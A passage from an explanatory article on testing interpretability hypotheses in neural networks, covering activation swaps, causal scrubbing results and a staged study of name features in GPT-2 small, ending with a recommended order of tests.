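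Swapping the complete activations of D and Q exposes the mistake, because Q is zero in the source too and the answer doesn't change. Complete swaps are safer in this respect, but they can create unusual combinations with the rest of the network. For example, groups C and S disagree on 5% of familiar inputs, but half the time when C's activations come from a random second input. A later unit that responds to disagreement will then be active far more often than usual.

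### Resampling what should not matter

A full explanation also requires the rest of the network to be irrelevant to the behaviour. The simplest way to test this is to keep the group and remove everything else. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of channels in an image classifier. With only the channels chosen for "black widow", the network could still recognise that class but no others. Removing only those channels left it able to recognise the other classes but not "black widow".

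*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a more thorough test. The researcher hypothesises which feature each part of the network computes and which parts feed into which. The procedure then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input that has the same value of that feature. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from any random input. The procedure makes all the replacements together, working back from the output to the input. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should stay the same. Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it keeps activations in their usual range.

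The table shows the test results for three hypotheses about the toy network. Recovered performance uses the earlier penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, on a scale from 0% (performance with shuffled labels) to 100% (performance of the intact network).

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered, in distribution | Accuracy, in distribution | Accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| C carries c and S is irrelevant | 77% | 100% | 100% |
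| C and S together carry c | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C carries s and S is irrelevant | 66% | 90.5% | 50% |

The second hypothesis is too coarse to identify which group matters, but it gets a perfect score because the procedure always takes C and S from the same input. The first is more informative and nearly right, but it scores only 77% because S makes the network more confident when the features agree. The third assigns C the wrong feature and scores only 11 points lower than the first in distribution, though its accuracy falls to chance on out-of-distribution inputs. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the data, and that confusing two highly correlated features will barely lower a hypothesis's score.

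Scores also fell as hypotheses became more specific in Redwood Research's own experiments. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood proposed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. When the hypothesis also specified how two of these heads check the number of brackets and the first symbol, it recovered 88% of performance. When it instead specified how the third head checks nesting, it recovered 84%, and with both accounts it recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, a standard explanation of how the model continues a repeated sequence recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after several additions to the explanation, including comparison of three consecutive words instead of one.

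Scrubbing a network under a false hypothesis can improve its performance. If two groups each add the same random noise g, with a variance of 1, to the sum, the total noise has a variance of 4. Resampling the groups independently cuts this to 2, so the scrubbed network may do better because the hypothesis left out their connection. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. One author later commented that the poor scores had led the team to abandon interpretability, and that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Someone replied with a list of small models whose explanations had held up well, including one for modular arithmetic.

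### A staged study of name features

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combines several of these tests in five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, testing their causal effects, checking them on altered inputs and evaluating them as monitors. It demonstrates the stages on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about two people and a gift. The intact model rated the right name about 42 times as likely as the wrong one, based on an average difference of 3.73 on a natural-log scale.

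Munigety first located the relevant attention heads by swapping activations between prompts, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer where those heads were most important. For each of 16 names, the autoencoder had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. When a feature's name was the right answer, ablating that feature lowered the model's preference for the name by an average of 0.67, roughly halving the odds. Ablating it had almost no effect on other prompts. This is good evidence that the features contribute to predicting the names they respond to.

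With the 15 most selective features ablated together, the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant ways to do the task, but this experiment hardly tests that. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so ablating them removes at most one feature for any prompt's answer. A loss of 0.67 on ten of the 16 names would average about 0.42 over all 16, close to the actual loss of 0.39. Testing redundancy would require ablating several features for the same name.

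Munigety also reports that more selective features had smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, unrelated measurements would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The paper's claim that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects is wrong, because in its own figures the feature for "Dan" had a smaller effect than the one for "Adam".

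The test on altered inputs is more useful. When Munigety changed the wording to "it was John who handed a book to", the features remained nearly as active as before and still identified their names perfectly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Features can therefore stay aligned when a change of inputs roughly halves their causal importance, even within one task.

### An order for the tests

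The cheapest tests should come first, since the later ones need a precise hypothesis and carefully chosen inputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* adds a reason to spend time on the hypotheses themselves: if researchers test only the wrong ones, they can miss structure that is really there. For a new group, a sensible order is:

1. **State the claim.** Write down the heuristic, its likely rivals and the result that would count against it. Report how the discovery method chose the group and how many groups and heuristics the search covered.
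2. **Measure alignment.** Use new inputs, and include some on which the rival features disagree. Report signed correlations with every rival, along with a chance level that accounts for the search.
3. **Ablate the whole group.** Report the excess drop on both kinds of data, the replacement values, the change in confidence and the spread across random groups. If nothing changes, test likely backups before calling the group unimportant.
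4. **Remove the predicted part, then keep only that part.** Report how much variance each edit removes, whether a probe can still read the heuristic, and what happens when an equally large random edit replaces it. Repeat the removal for each rival.
5. **Swap activations.** Choose sources for which the rivals predict different answers. Report how often the answer changes as each one predicts, and compare complete swaps with partial ones.
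6. **Resample the rest of the network.** Report the score for the hypothesis next to those for a coarser version and for the best rival, using both accuracy and confidence.

A group that passes the third step but fails the fourth and fifth should lose its label, though the evidence that the network depends on the group remains valid.
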